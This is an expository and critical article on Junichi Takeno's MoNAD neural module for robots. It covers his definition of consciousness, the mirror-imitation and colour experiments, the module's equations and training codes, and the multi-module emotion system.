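# Junichi Takeno's MoNAD: A Neural Module for Conscious Robots

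## What Takeno set out to build, and why

A MoNAD (Module of Nerves for Advanced Dynamics) is a small artificial neural network that the Japanese roboticist Junichi Takeno designed as a building block for conscious robots. Part of the network recognises what is going on around the robot, part of it chooses what the robot does next, and the two parts share some neurons. Takeno, a professor of computer science at Meiji University until 2021, holds that consciousness arises from agreement between what a system recognises and what it does, so he put recognition and action into one circuit. With his students, he connected several MoNADs into what he calls a conscious system, installed it on small wheeled robots, and had them imitate other robots and their own reflections.

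Takeno came to the subject through his work on robot cameras. In Meiji University's 2018 account, *The world has started paying attention to robots with human consciousness*, he recalls working on robot eyes around 1980 and wondering whether a machine that uses a camera to steer around an obstacle can be said to see it. In an interview in Wendland, Lahn and Vetter's *Roboter werden bald ein Bewusstsein besitzen* ("Robots will soon possess consciousness", 2021), he traces his later idea of using a mirror to a rainy evening in Freiburg. He saw what he took to be another Asian family hurrying towards his own along the shop fronts, then realised that he was looking at his own family's reflection in the unlit windows. Because a silhouette has no face to recognise, he concluded that movement must be what identifies a reflection, so his robots compare movements rather than appearances.

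Takeno (2008), in *A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition*, explains that he used a robot because every part of it can be inspected, whereas nobody can look inside a chimpanzee or a person and trace how it came to know its reflection. He hoped that understanding the mechanism would help with treating schizophrenia and other brain diseases, reviving people who have lost consciousness, and making artificial limbs that feel like the wearer's own. Takeno (2006), in *The Self-Aware Robot*, a booklet for general readers, adds a more commercial aim. He thought existing AI had reached a deadlock and wanted to develop a new kind for cars, interpreting and nursing.

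### Neural networks and the mirror test

An artificial neuron is a simple calculation. It takes numbers *x₁ … xₙ* from other neurons or sensors, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant offset *b*, and passes the sum through a function *f* that usually maps it to a fixed range: *y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)*. Designers arrange neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. The network's behavior depends on its weights.

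In supervised learning, a person supplies example inputs with their correct outputs. The network's error *E* is typically the average squared difference between the correct outputs and the ones it produced. Backpropagation, the standard way to reduce *E*, works from the last layer back to the first, calculating how much *E* would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers *E*, and the procedure repeats until *E* falls below a chosen limit. Takeno's group used backpropagation in its first simulations, and Akimoto and Takeno, in *A Study of a Conscious Robot* (2010), still describe all their networks as supervised. So a person decided beforehand what the robot should recognise and how it should respond, which accounts for some of the agreement between recognition and response in a trained MoNAD.

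A recurrent network takes some of its output back as input at the next step, which gives it a short memory. A MoNAD receives its own last motor command and the result of its last act of recognition along with each new sensor reading. According to Takeno, this feedback gives the robot information about its own body.

The American psychologist Gordon Gallup ran the mirror test in 1970, before any of this work in robotics. He gave four young chimpanzees 80 hours with a mirror, then anaesthetised them and painted a dye they could neither smell nor feel on an eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. After they woke, he watched them for half an hour without the mirror and counted one touch to the marked spots. When he put the mirror back, he counted between four and ten. Gallup reasoned that an animal that uses its reflection to find a mark on its own head takes the reflection for itself.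 Daniel Povinelli later suggested that the animal may only see an odd thing in the mirror that it can control by moving, and that it could find the mark this way without thinking that the thing is itself.

Takeno's robot imitates whatever is in front of it while its program counts how often the two movements agree, which Takeno calls the coincidence rate. This differs from Gallup's test because nobody puts a mark on the robot for it to find. Matching movements is close to the control Povinelli had in mind, so even a very high rate would not rule out his interpretation. The mirror matters to Takeno because people start to recognise themselves in one at about the age of two, and he takes that ability as a sign of self-consciousness. He thinks a physical explanation of this ability may lead to an explanation of consciousness.

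### From imitation to a definition

Takeno argues for his definition most fully in *Consistency between Cognition and Behavior Creates Consciousness*, a paper with Inaba first presented in 2003. It starts from two findings outside robotics. Giacomo Rizzolatti's group at Parma had discovered mirror neurons in monkeys, cells that fire both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Brain imaging then suggested that humans have similar regions. The same nervous tissue was apparently involved in both seeing an act and doing it.

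The other finding came from the psychologist Merlin Donald, who argued that imitation came before language in human evolution. Speech is perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 years old, yet human ancestors were hunting in groups and dividing their labour 1.5 million years ago. Donald proposed that they communicated by mimesis, producing and recognising imitative signals. Inaba and Takeno infer that self-consciousness arose from learning by imitation. They say such learning works by keeping what one perceives consistent with what one does, so they define consciousness as "consistency of cognition and behavior".

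The last step of the argument doesn't follow. Even if consciousness grew out of imitation, and imitation needs perception and action to match, the matching could be a precondition for consciousness without being consciousness itself. The paper is also unclear about the order of events, because it treats telling oneself from others as both a requirement for imitation and a product of it. Monkeys, in which the Parma group found mirror neurons, generally fail Gallup's test unless someone first trains them with mirrors, so mirror neurons are not enough for mirror recognition. Takeno can accept this, since he borrows only the design idea of neurons that serve both perception and action.

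By 2008 he was drawing on philosophy too. Takeno lists four sources for the definition. The first is Edmund Husserl's observation that people can be aware of being aware, and the second is Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that consciousness is inseparable from bodily response. The third is imitation, in infants and in evolution, and the fourth is mirror neurons. He connects them through the idea that being conscious means, above all, being aware that one is behaving. In the interview with Wendland and colleagues, he adds the group's working assumptions: that everyone has a subjective consciousness, that everyone has the same picture of it, and that neurons produce it through a special architecture that can refer to itself. The MoNAD is his candidate for that architecture, and he named it after the monads of the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz.

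The wording of the definition has changed over the years in a way that affects its meaning. For Inaba and Takeno, consciousness *is* the consistency. Suzuki, Inaba and Takeno (2005), in *Conscious Robot That Distinguishes Between Self and Others and Implements Imitation Behavior*, write that the consistency "generates" consciousness, and the 2008 article calls it the "origin" of consciousness. If the two are identical, any machine whose recognition and action agree is conscious by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. A thermostat that registers cold and turns on the heating would seem to qualify, though Takeno would presumably reply that it has no loop through which it registers its own act. If consistency is instead a cause, the claim is an ordinary scientific one, but testing it requires an independent sign that consciousness has appeared, and Takeno chose the mirror for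 this purpose.

The most testable idea in the early work concerns how people tell their own movements from someone else's. Inaba and Takeno suppose that a person watching a hand move takes in a model of the movement. They conjecture that the person then attributes the movement according to how far the information they perceive diverges from the information they use to act. If the divergence is small, they take the movement to be their own, and if it is large, they take it to be someone else's. A person's own hand in a mirror should diverge very little, so they recognise it as theirs.

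The conjecture came without a measure of divergence or a cut-off between small and large, though the coincidence rate later supplied the measure. The conjecture also has the awkward consequence that a stranger who copied someone closely enough would count as that person's self. In the first planned test, a robot would converse with other robots and with its own reflection by flashing rows of lamps, and would have to tell which partner was the reflection. Inaba and Takeno proposed this as a test for consciousness, a counterpart to the Turing test. The group's later published mirror experiments used movement instead of light.

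### Five steps, and two ways to pass a mirror test

Takeno sets out the route from definition to robot in five steps:

1. Define consciousness.
2. Turn the definition into a conceptual model.
3. Replace the conceptual model with a neural network.
4. Put the network into a robot.
5. Have the robot recognise its own mirror image.

Only the fifth step can fail in a way that others can observe. The other steps are design decisions, and success at the end shows that together they can produce the behaviour, but not that the first decision was right.

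He also sets conditions for a fair attempt. The robot must start without complete information about itself, like a child who has never seen its own face. The explanation must cover the change from not recognising the reflection to recognising it. The robot must cope with an imperfect mirror, and its programs should account for other known facts about consciousness, such as awareness of other people. The condition about development is the hardest to meet, and none of the three experiments in the 2008 article follows a robot from failure to success.

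Takeno distinguishes his project from those of other groups whose robots seemed to pass a mirror test. He assigns the work of Kevin Gold and of Pentti Haikonen to an "engineering-based approach", which aims at the performance and leaves human consciousness unexplained. He points out that a program can recognise family members and their smiles without using anything like human cognition. His own approach, which he shares with Jun Tani, Mitsuo Kawato and Igor Aleksander, treats consciousness as a physical phenomenon and tries to build it. He expects this approach to explain more and suggest more hypotheses, and he compares choosing it to preferring Copernicus's astronomy to the Earth-centred kind.

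Takeno grants that ordinary recognition and control programs, with no connection to consciousness, could reproduce the functions of consciousness, though he thinks mirror recognition would be hard to achieve that way. But if an ordinary program could pass a mirror test, then passing is weak evidence that a MoNAD robot is conscious. The two approaches differ in the theory behind the machine, so the case for the MoNAD has to rest on that theory's explanatory power.

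The first objection to the theory is that Takeno stipulated its definition of consciousness. In the 2008 article he calls it "my subjective definition of consciousness", and Komatsu and Takeno, in *Research and Development of Conscious Robot* (2010), concede at the outset that no definition is universally accepted. Inaba and Takeno also stretch the definition to cover qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, by proposing that a quale is a behaviour or the memory of one. Many philosophers would say that this describes something other than qualia.

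Takeno replies that research has to start from some definition. He argues that researchers can study the brain indefinitely, or keep combining recognition programs in the hope that consciousness emerges, but in the end they must still decide whether the result is consciousness. In his view, those who always put off the definition never get started. In the interview he goes further and calls building and understanding the same process.

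I think the reply justifies having a working definition.

It gives no reason to prefer this definition. In the 2006 booklet, Takeno describes a method he credits to Husserl, which is to form a hypothesis about something unknown, check it against the phenomena, and use the results to form a better hypothesis that more people accept. By that standard, the definition should have been open to revision. Between 2003 and 2010 the group changed robots and added modules for emotion, but Akimoto and Takeno still begin from the same definition. The divergence conjecture could have failed, since a robot might have matched an independent twin as well as it matched its reflection, but it matched its reflection better. Failure, though, would have counted against an account of telling self from other and left the link between consistency and consciousness as open as before.

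### The published record

Takeno applied for a Japanese patent in June 2002, under a title that his papers translate as "How to make a consciousness of robot". Two conference papers followed in 2003. One was the paper by Inaba and Takeno, whose 2004 journal version is free to read in full. The other, "New Paradigm 'Consistency of cognition and behavior'", appeared at CCCT, a conference on communication and control. Another CCCT paper, in 2004, was about imitation. Takeno dates the first successful mirror experiments to 1 September 2004.

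The group presented those experiments and the recurrent network behind them at two conferences in June 2005. Suzuki, Inaba and Takeno spoke at IEA/AIE in Bari, and Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki (2005) presented *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot* at CIRA in Espoo. Only the abstracts of both papers are available without a subscription. The CIRA abstract lists four test conditions, including one with a partner robot that moves at random. The 2008 article reports three and omits the random partner.

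Staedter (2005) publicized the robot in December 2005 with *Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness*, an article for Discovery News. Takeno wrote the 2006 booklet to answer the reactions. His 2008 article dates the booklet to August 2005, but that cannot be right, because the booklet replies to a December news story and is itself dated 1 August 2006.

Two conference papers then added emotion: "A Conscious Robot with Emotion" by Shirakura, Suzuki and Takeno in 2006, and "Realization of an emotional robot and imitation behavior" by Igarashi and colleagues in 2007. The journal article of December 2008 covers the original mirror experiments again and is the fullest freely available account of them. Torigoe, Igarashi and colleagues published "Creation of a robot that is conscious of its experiences" in 2009. Two papers followed in 2010, one by Komatsu and Takeno and the other by Akimoto and Takeno,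 and both are free to read in full. The 2010 papers and the 2004 and 2008 articles are the places to start for anyone rebuilding the module.

Takeno gathered the work into a book, *Creation of a Conscious Robot* (2012), which some library catalogues date to 2013. The second edition, retitled *Self-Aware Robots: On the Path to Machine Consciousness*, came out in April 2022 and adds "Pavlovian" robots, robots that detect the unknown, and a model of multiple personality disorder. At least one group elsewhere has taken up the module. Shoubaky and Sharari, working in Jordan, modelled a conscious system of the same general design, also with supervised learning, in *Learning Efficiency of Consciousness System for Robot Using Artificial Neural Network* (2014).

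## Building and training one module

Takeno's module has eight parts. Sensor readings, S, go into a cognition network, which identifies what is happening around the robot and outputs the result as a short string of bits, the label RL. A second label, BL, represents the module's next action, and a behaviour network uses it to produce a motor command, M. The module then receives its last command back as somatic feedback, M′. The neurons common to both networks form the shared layer, which Komatsu and Takeno call the module's "central core" because information about recognition and action meets there.

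The published diagrams show the same parts but number the connections differently. In Akimoto and Takeno's diagram, path p2 leads to the motors, but in Komatsu and Takeno's it returns the previous label. Shoubaky and Sharari spell the name "ModNAD" and in one place write B′ for the feedback. Anyone rebuilding the module is better off following the signals by letter than by path number.

### One time step

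The 2008 and 2010 papers describe the update in words. Their descriptions amount to three rules, with *t* counting the steps, *F* standing for the cognition network and *G* for the behaviour network:

- RL(*t*) = *F*( S(*t*), BL(*t*−1), M′(*t*) )
- M(*t*) = *G*( S(*t*), BL(*t*−1), M′(*t*) )
- BL(*t*) = RL(*t*), unless a higher module supplies a different value

The feedback M′(*t*) is simply M(*t*−1), the command from the step before.

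Akimoto and Takeno say that M depends on BL but don't specify whether they mean the old value or the one just copied from RL. Komatsu and Takeno give both networks the label from the previous step, as does Takeno in the 2008 article, so the old value is the safer choice. With the new value, the robot would react one step sooner, but the module would have to finish recognising before it could start choosing a movement.

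The simplest network that fits the rules has a single layer of shared neurons, whose outputs Takeno labels *K*:

- *K* = *f*( *W*₁S + *W*₂BL + *W*₃M′ + *a* )
- RL = *f*( *U* *K* + *b* )
- M = *f*( *V* *K* + *c* )

Each capital *W*, *U* or *V* is a table of weights, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constant offsets. This is a reconstruction, since neither of the 2010 papers states how many neurons the shared layer has, what *f* is or how large the training steps are. *New Architecture of Robot Consciousness and the Robot Mind*, the 50-page ninth chapter of Takeno's 2012 book, is the most likely place to find these details. Engineers call a network that feeds its outputs back to its inputs in this way a Jordan network, and they can build one with standard software in a few lines of code.

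Two loops run through the shared layer. In the body loop, *K* produces M, which returns as M′. In the label loop, *K* produces RL, which becomes BL and also returns. M′ is a copy of the motor command, not a measurement of what the wheels did, so if a wheel slips during an advance, M′ is still "advance". Physiologists would call M′ an efference copy, a record of a command sent to the muscles.

The copy is still useful because the infrared reading alone could not show which of the two robots had moved. Suppose a robot and its partner stand facing each other, so that BL is "both stop" and M′ is "stop". The partner rolls forward and the robot's infrared reading rises. The cognition network should now give "one advances", and the behaviour network, trained to imitate, should give "advance". At the next step the reading rises again, but M′ is now "advance", so the label can change to "both advance".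 The module therefore registers its own movement one step late.

The label loop keeps running even when nothing outside changes, and the previous label influences the next recognition. Akimoto and Takeno say this lets the module generate "artificial inner thoughts and expectations". In the equations, RL(*t*) depends partly on RL(*t*−1), so the label may take several passes to settle.

### Training by example

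Shoubaky and Sharari give the most concrete account of a training set, for a module that imitates three movements. They code the movements as 00 for advance, 01 for stop and 11 for retreat. The labels for what the robot and its partner are doing together have three bits:

| Situation | Label |
|---|---|
| Both advance | 000 |
| One advances | 001 |
| Both stop | 010 |
| One retreats | 100 |
| Both retreat | 111 |

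The researchers prepared 27 training patterns, each pairing values for S, M′ and the previous label with the correct outputs. The paper does not list the patterns, but three inputs with three possible values each would give 27 combinations. Backpropagation then adjusted the weights until the summed error fell below 0.01, which took about 900 training steps.

These codes need changing before reuse. A robot and its partner can each make three movements, which gives nine joint states, but the table has only five labels. The label "One advances" does not record which robot advances, and two labels apply when one robot advances while the other retreats. A module meant to tell self from other needs at least separate bits for each robot's movement.

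The group often says that the module learns to behave while it recognises and learns to recognise while it behaves. Training both outputs together gives this claim a precise meaning. The total error is the error in RL plus the error in M. A weight leading into the shared layer affects both, so backpropagation adds the two corrections before changing it. A mistake in recognition therefore alters neurons that the behaviour network also uses, which can help when the two tasks need similar information but can hurt otherwise. This happens only during training, and the robot in the 2010 experiments was trained beforehand.

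Shoubaky and Sharari supplied the feedback values by hand during training instead of letting the untrained module produce its own, a technique engineers call teacher forcing. The group's first simulations show why this is a good idea.

### What the first simulations showed

Inaba and Takeno ran these simulations in 2003, before the group had its recurrent module. They used plain networks with three inputs, a middle layer and three outputs, and trained them to perform logical operations on three-bit numbers. NOT turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and Inaba and Takeno do not explain how they applied it to three bits.

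According to *Hierarchically Modular Dynamical Neural Network* (2022), the original perceptron of the 1950s could not learn XOR, and research slowed until a method for training several layers revived the field in 1986. A single neuron that fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ exceeds a threshold *θ* would need *w*₁ > *θ* and *w*₂ > *θ* to fire for either input alone. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so *θ* cannot be negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ also exceeds *θ*, so the neuron fires when both inputs are 1, where XOR requires it not to. Adding a middle layer solves the problem but slows learning.

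Inaba and Takeno then joined two networks in series, one representing cognition and the other behaviour. The third of the resulting five layers was both the output of the first network and the input of the second. Finally, they joined three networks in a chain. The first flipped the even-numbered bits, the second flipped the odd-numbered bits and the third flipped them all, so that 101 became 111, then 010, then 101 again. Because the last output equalled the first input, they could feed it back to the start to form a loop. A "circulation threshold" delayed this feedback until the output was close enough to the correct value. Training stopped when the error reached 0.01.

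| Network | Task | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single | XOR | 750 |
| Single | NOT | 139 |
| Two in series | XOR, then NOT | 750 |
| Two in series | NOT, then XOR | 427 |
| Three in series | Bit flips, no circulation | 171 |
| Three in a loop | Bit flips, threshold 1.2 | Not finished at 1,000 |
| Three in a loop | Bit flips, threshold 0.8 | 350 |
| Three in a loop | Bit flips, threshold 0.4 | 163 |

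They concluded that joining cognition and behaviour does not slow learning and can speed it up. The first claim is reasonable for these tasks, because two separate networks trained side by side would finish when the slower one did, at step 750, and the joined pair also took 750 steps. The exact match suggests that both runs began with the same weights and that errors in NOT never reached the layers learning XOR. If so, the connection to the second network did not help the first, and the mutual learning that the group later attributed to the shared layer was not yet happening.

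The evidence for a speed-up is weaker. Inaba and Takeno think that the second network learned XOR faster after NOT because the first network happened to pass on values that suited XOR. But once a network has learned NOT, it turns the eight possible three-bit numbers into the same eight in a different order, so the XOR network receives the same set of inputs as before. Any advantage must have arisen by chance or early in training, while the first network's NOT outputs were still partly wrong.

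Chance is hard to rule out, because backpropagation usually starts from random weights, and the number of steps can vary a great deal depending on those weights. Inaba and Takeno show one learning curve for each condition they plot and report no repeats from different starting weights. They also tried other operations, including AND, OR and NAND, and say that learning never became less efficient. They mention a gain of "several tens of percent" for NOT followed by NAND, but give no step counts for it.

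The gain from the loop, 163 steps against 171, is under 5 per cent and could easily be noise. Closing the loop too early does much more harm, because an untrained network's output is mostly wrong and feeding it back trains the first layer on wrong inputs with correct answers as targets. A MoNAD has two feedback paths, so it is better to supply correct values for M′ and BL at first and let the module use its own outputs once they are nearly right. A rebuilder could check the rest in minutes by running each condition fifty times and reporting the spread.

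These figures are the numbers of steps the networks took to fit a small table of known answers, so they are not evidence for or against consciousness. Inaba and Takeno did not test the networks on any input left out of training.

### Showing the robot a colour it had not learned

Akimoto and Takeno came closer to testing the theory in 2010. They reasoned that if consciousness depends on consistency between cognition and behaviour, something measurable should change when that consistency breaks down. They taught an e-puck, a small commercial wheeled robot, to advance when it saw green, stop at red and back up at blue, and then showed it black.

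The robot's camera took about one picture a second, and the program analysed its red, green and blue values. RL and BL each had five bits, three for the colour and two for the robot's own behaviour. Akimoto and Takeno compared the two labels bit by bit and called the difference the P-error. When it fell below 0.0002, they judged that no gap remained between cognition and behaviour.

The P-error presumably measures how much the label has changed since the previous pass, so a small value would mean that the label has settled. The module constantly copies RL to BL, so the two should be identical unless BL still holds the label from the previous pass when the program compares them.

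An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that a pattern close to 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 is forming:

| Pass | BL (previous label) | RL (new label) | Sum of squared differences | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.05, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.98, 0.03, 0.02, 0.97, 0.04 | 0.0207 | 0.00414 |
| 2 | 0.98, 0.03, 0.02, 0.97, 0.04 | 0.99, 0.02, 0.01, 0.98, 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

Akimoto and Takeno define the P-error as "the sum of the mean squared error of the bits", which could mean either the sum or the mean of the squared errors. On the first pass, the P-error is far above the limit. On the second, every bit has moved by only 0.01, and the mean falls below 0.0002 but the sum does not. The choice changes how many passes the robot appears to need, so anyone rebuilding the robot should report which one they used.

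In the experiment, the three learned colours took three or four passes and black took five to ten. The robot rolled back and forth in front of black, and its emotion modules signalled displeasure as the number of passes increased. Akimoto and Takeno conclude that the robot could perceive something it had never experienced.

The loop settled more slowly on black, but they chose black because they expected the robot to identify it easily as unknown, since it contains no colour information. A program that checked whether the red, green and blue values added up to a very low total would also have identified it. Black was also the only unlearned colour, and the paper does not report how many times they showed each colour. The number of trials matters because one range ends at four passes and the other starts at five.

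Yellow would have been a harder test. A camera registers yellow as a mixture of red and green, and a network trained on those two colours might settle on one of them within three passes. The P-error would then be low and the robot would show pleasure, although its answer was wrong. The main weakness of the measure is that it detects only hesitation, so it can't distinguish a mistake made without hesitation from a correct answer. An instruction from a higher module could cause the opposite error, because it changes BL and so creates a gap between the labels even when the robot has recognised everything correctly.

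The robot's behaviour is hard to interpret because the account omits two details. Akimoto and Takeno list rolling back and forth as the robot's response to an unlearned colour, but don't say whether they programmed this response or whether it came from a label that kept changing. They also say that the robot eventually identified black, but not what it identified black as. They planned to try more complex colours, and Kushiro and Takeno (2011) continued the line of work in *Development of a robot that cognizes and learns unknown events*.

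Even a better version of the experiment would not test the theory's central claim. Many recurrent networks take longer to settle on unfamiliar inputs, and engineers can use the delay as a warning without any theory of consciousness. The P-error does add a working definition of inconsistency, which the early papers lacked.

### Does the module give its symbols meaning?

Takeno also makes a larger claim, that the MoNAD solves the symbol grounding problem. The claim appears in his 2006 booklet, in a section called "Solution of Symbol Grounding Problem", and again in the 2008 article. The problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990, is how the symbols inside a machine can mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who read them. Similarly, someone who knows no words of a language can't learn it from a dictionary that defines every word using other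 words in that language. Takeno's reason is that the MoNAD can learn how its symbols relate to the environment.

This has some merit, because the labels connect to sensors on one side and to motors on the other, and Harnad himself proposed neural networks as a way of connecting elementary symbols to sensory input. But he also wanted a system to build new symbols from grounded ones, as someone who knows horses and stripes can understand "zebra" from a description. The colour experiment used a fixed set of labels and did not combine them to form new ones.

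The harder problem is that Akimoto and Takeno decided that red was a category and that it called for stopping, and they supplied the correct outputs. Takeno could reply that children also learn colour words from adults, and that the bits in a label are no more arbitrary than the sound of a word. That would answer the objection to the codes but not the one to the categories, because a child has its own reasons to tell ripe fruit from unripe, whereas nothing in the robot's training made it useful to stop at red except the designers' instruction.

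The labels may not guide the robot. The behaviour network receives S directly as well as BL, so it could learn to set the wheels from the camera input alone and ignore the label. If the label and the camera always agree in training, the training error does not penalise this shortcut. Including patterns in which they disagree would fix this. A rebuilder could then show the robot red while writing the label for green into BL. If the robot advanced, the label would have some of the influence on behaviour that Takeno attributes to it.

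His claim about the binding problem is less well supported. The brain handles colour, shape and movement partly in separate regions, and the binding problem is how these features are combined so that people see, for example, one red ball rolling. Takeno's only argument in the 2008 article is that the system "can cycle through cognition-behavior". But binding is difficult only when features can be mixed up, as when a red square and a blue circle are in view together. The colour robot detected one colour at a time and the imitating robot had one partner, so neither had anything to mix up. The system's designer had also already joined colour and behaviour by placing their bits side by side in one label.

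The group also compares the shared neurons to mirror neurons. The wiring suggests the comparison, since every shared neuron receives input about the outside world and the robot's last command, and sends its output to both networks. But a mirror neuron responds to the same action whether performed or observed. A shared neuron in a MoNAD might respond to a partner's advance and to the robot's own retreat, and training would not correct this as long as RL and M came out right. The 2008 and 2010 papers report no recordings from the shared layer that would settle whether its neurons behave like mirror neurons. An easy test would be to record each shared neuron while the robot stands still and watches a partner advance, and again while the robot advances with no partner in view. If the comparison holds, the same neurons should respond to advancing in both cases and not to stopping or retreating.

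## Combining modules into a conscious system

A MoNAD trained to imitate copies its partner even when copying drives the robot into a wall. To fix this, Takeno added modules that monitor conditions such as distance or collisions, and put another module above them that can change what the imitating module does next.

Modules connect through their labels. A higher module takes the RL labels of the modules below it as its S, in place of raw sensor readings, and can write its output into a lower module's BL. This can change both what the lower module recognises next and how it moves. Shoubaky and Sharari describe this as altering the module's "expectation of behaviour". The change takes at least one step to reach the wheels.

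### Three modules on the Khepera II

For the mirror experiments in his 2008 article, Takeno used a Khepera II, a small commercial robot with infrared sensors, and ran three modules on it. The imitation module recognised the partner's movement and commanded the same one. The distance module measured the gap to the partner and moved the robot back when the gap was small and forward when it was large. These two modules could easily conflict because they controlled the same wheels. If a nearby partner advanced, the imitation module would command an advance and the distance module a retreat. A settlement module above them restricted what they could do.

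Takeno describes the three modules as simple versions of reasoning, feelings and association. He doesn't say why an imitating robot needs to measure distance, but imitation alone would cause problems in front of a mirror. A reflection never moves first, so a robot that only imitated would never start moving, and if it did start forward, it would follow its advancing image into the glass. A rule about distance can get the robot moving when it is far from the mirror and turn it back when it is close.

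The article leaves out the settlement module's training examples, so anyone rebuilding the system has to decide which command takes priority. The imitation module could control the wheels within a middle range of distances, with the distance module taking over outside it. Counting successful imitations also needs separate code. A program that Takeno calls the LED controller compares the labels for the robot and its partner and lights a blue lamp when they match, so the comparison appears to happen outside the MoNADs.

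### Six modules on the e-puck

Komatsu and Takeno used a larger system on the e-puck. It kept the imitation module, replaced the Khepera II's one distance module with four modules for emotions and feelings, and put an association module at the top.

| Module | Subsystem | Main input | What its label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Reason | Infrared sensors, last motor command | Movements of the robot and its partner |
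| Pain | Emotion-feelings | Touch sensor | Collision with the mirror |
| Solitude | Emotion-feelings | Infrared sensors | Loss of the mirror image |
| Pleasant | Emotion-feelings | Labels for imitation, pain and solitude | Things are going well |
| Unpleasant | Emotion-feelings | Labels for imitation, pain and solitude | Things are going badly |
| Association | Association | Labels for imitation, pleasant and unpleasant | Combined state, used to choose the next behaviour |

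The group classes pain and solitude as emotions, and pleasantness and unpleasantness as feelings. Each emotion registers one condition, and the feelings combine these conditions with whether the imitation succeeds or fails. Akimoto and Takeno compare them to human emotions, which help people avoid danger. Their association subsystem has to find behaviour that will eventually make the robot's state pleasant.

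Solitude and pain both mark obstacles to the mirror experiment. Shoubaky and Sharari explain that solitude matters because a robot whose sensor registers nothing can't imitate, and without imitation it can't learn to recognise itself. Pain matters to them because a collision also interrupts the imitation.

Komatsu and Takeno say that the robot avoided disturbances "consciously" because they had added feelings, and they credit the emotion and feeling modules with the success of their new mirror experiments. But they report no run with these modules switched off, and they had also changed the robot's hardware since the Khepera II experiments, so their results don't show how much of the success came from the feelings and how much from the hardware.

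An apparent drawback of the change is that the pain module responds only after a collision, whereas the distance module turned the robot back when it came close to the mirror. Komatsu and Takeno acknowledge that the robot did not change its behaviour until it met a disturbance, and they hoped that a later version would learn to anticipate one. But the six-module design is easier to extend. A designer could add a low-battery module, connect it to the unpleasant module and retrain that part without changing the kind of input the association module receives.

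### A collision, step by step

Shoubaky and Sharari give the fullest account of how the modules work together. Their "ModNAD" system has the same six modules, although they call the two feelings "comfort" and "discomfort". They designed it for a Khepera II, and it detects collisions through the motors. A PID controller, a standard device for holding a motor at a chosen speed, measures the difference between that speed and the actual one. If something holds the wheels back, this difference grows, and the pain module represents it as pain.

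With their bit codes filled in, a collision goes like this:

1. The robot and its image both advance. The imitation module's label is 000 ("both advance"), its motor command is 00 ("advance") and the pain label is 000 ("no pain").
2. The robot hits the mirror. The motor command and M′ are both still "advance", but the speed error rises.
3. The pain module's label changes to 011 ("pain") or 111 ("lots of pain").
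4. The discomfort module receives the new pain label along with the labels for imitation and solitude, and its own label changes to a high level of discomfort.
5. The association module receives "both advance" together with high discomfort. Its label now represents advancing as uncomfortable, and its output is "retreat".
6. This output replaces the imitation module's BL. At the next step the behaviour network produces 11 ("retreat"), and the robot backs away.
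7. The image backs away too, so the robot and its partner are again doing the same thing and the imitation continues.

When the mirror stops the robot, the reflection also stops. Without the override, the robot would keep pushing or stop against the glass.

Shoubaky and Sharari do not say what ends the retreat, but by the same logic, the robot would back away from its receding image until the infrared sensor could no longer detect it. The solitude module would register the loss, discomfort would rise again, and the association module could send the robot forward. Pain and solitude together would keep the robot moving back and forth in front of the mirror, which would give it many movements to compare.

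The speed of the reaction depends on the order in which the program updates the modules, which the paper does not specify. If the program works upwards from pain to discomfort to association within one time step, the retreat command follows one step after the pain module detects the collision. If all the modules update at once, using labels from the previous step, each level adds a delay and the retreat begins after three steps. Anyone rebuilding the system also has to choose the label the association module sends down. "Both retreat" (111) would describe what is about to happen in front of a mirror, but "one retreats" (100) would also fit the published list.

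### Codes and training

The labels for pain and comfort each have four levels:

| Level | Pain | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 000 |
| A little | 100 | 001 |
| Moderate | 011 | 100 |
| A lot | 111 | 110 |

These codes make the task harder than necessary. The codes for the neighbouring levels "a little pain" and "pain" differ in all three bits, as do those for "no pain" and "lots of pain". A small misjudgement therefore produces the largest possible error during backpropagation. The sequence 000, 001, 011, 111 would avoid this because each level differs from the next by one bit.

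The modules also differ slightly in their wiring. The four emotion and feeling modules have no motor output, since their only job is to represent the robot's state. The association module has an output but no somatic feedback, because it has no motors of its own. Small three-layer networks connect the lower emotion modules to comfort and discomfort. Shoubaky and Sharari trained every network to the same error limit of about 0.01:

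| Network | Training patterns | Approximate training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 27 | 900 |
| Pain and solitude | 32 each | 900 |
| Comfort and discomfort | 32 each | 400 |
| Association | 72 | 900 |
| Connection to comfort | 32 | 3,000 |
| Connection to discomfort | 32 | 40,000 |

The paper concludes that the design learns efficiently, but its abstract and conclusion give only the figures of 900 and 400. They omit the figure for the connection to discomfort, which needed more than forty times as many steps as the imitation module. This may be partly because that network has to translate one irregular set of codes into another. The paper also does not compare the design with any other type of network, so even the lower figures cannot show that it is unusually efficient.

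Shoubaky and Sharari describe Takeno's design, using the same definition of consciousness and nearly the same name for the module, but their reference list does not include him. They state in the abstract that a robot performed tasks with the system, but in the body of the paper they report only training the networks and say they will install the system on a robot later. They planned to have the robot imitate its reflection, a robot under its control, another conscious robot and a robot moving at random, but they report no results from these trials. The paper's codes and training figures are useful to someone rebuilding the system, but the paper does not independently replicate the Meiji experiments.

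### Is the top module a homunculus?

The association module receives information from all the others and ultimately determines what the robot does. This makes it look like a homunculus, a little person inside the head who watches the input from the senses and works the controls. A homunculus would not explain the mind, because its own mind would need explaining, and a second homunculus inside it would have the same problem. Inaba and Takeno reject the idea of a homunculus at the start of their paper, and Takeno's 2006 booklet has a section called "Avoiding infinite retreat".

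In the 2008 article, Takeno argues that the settlement module is not a homunculus or "central control tower" because information from the lower modules determines what it does. Shoubaky and Sharari make the same argument about the association module.

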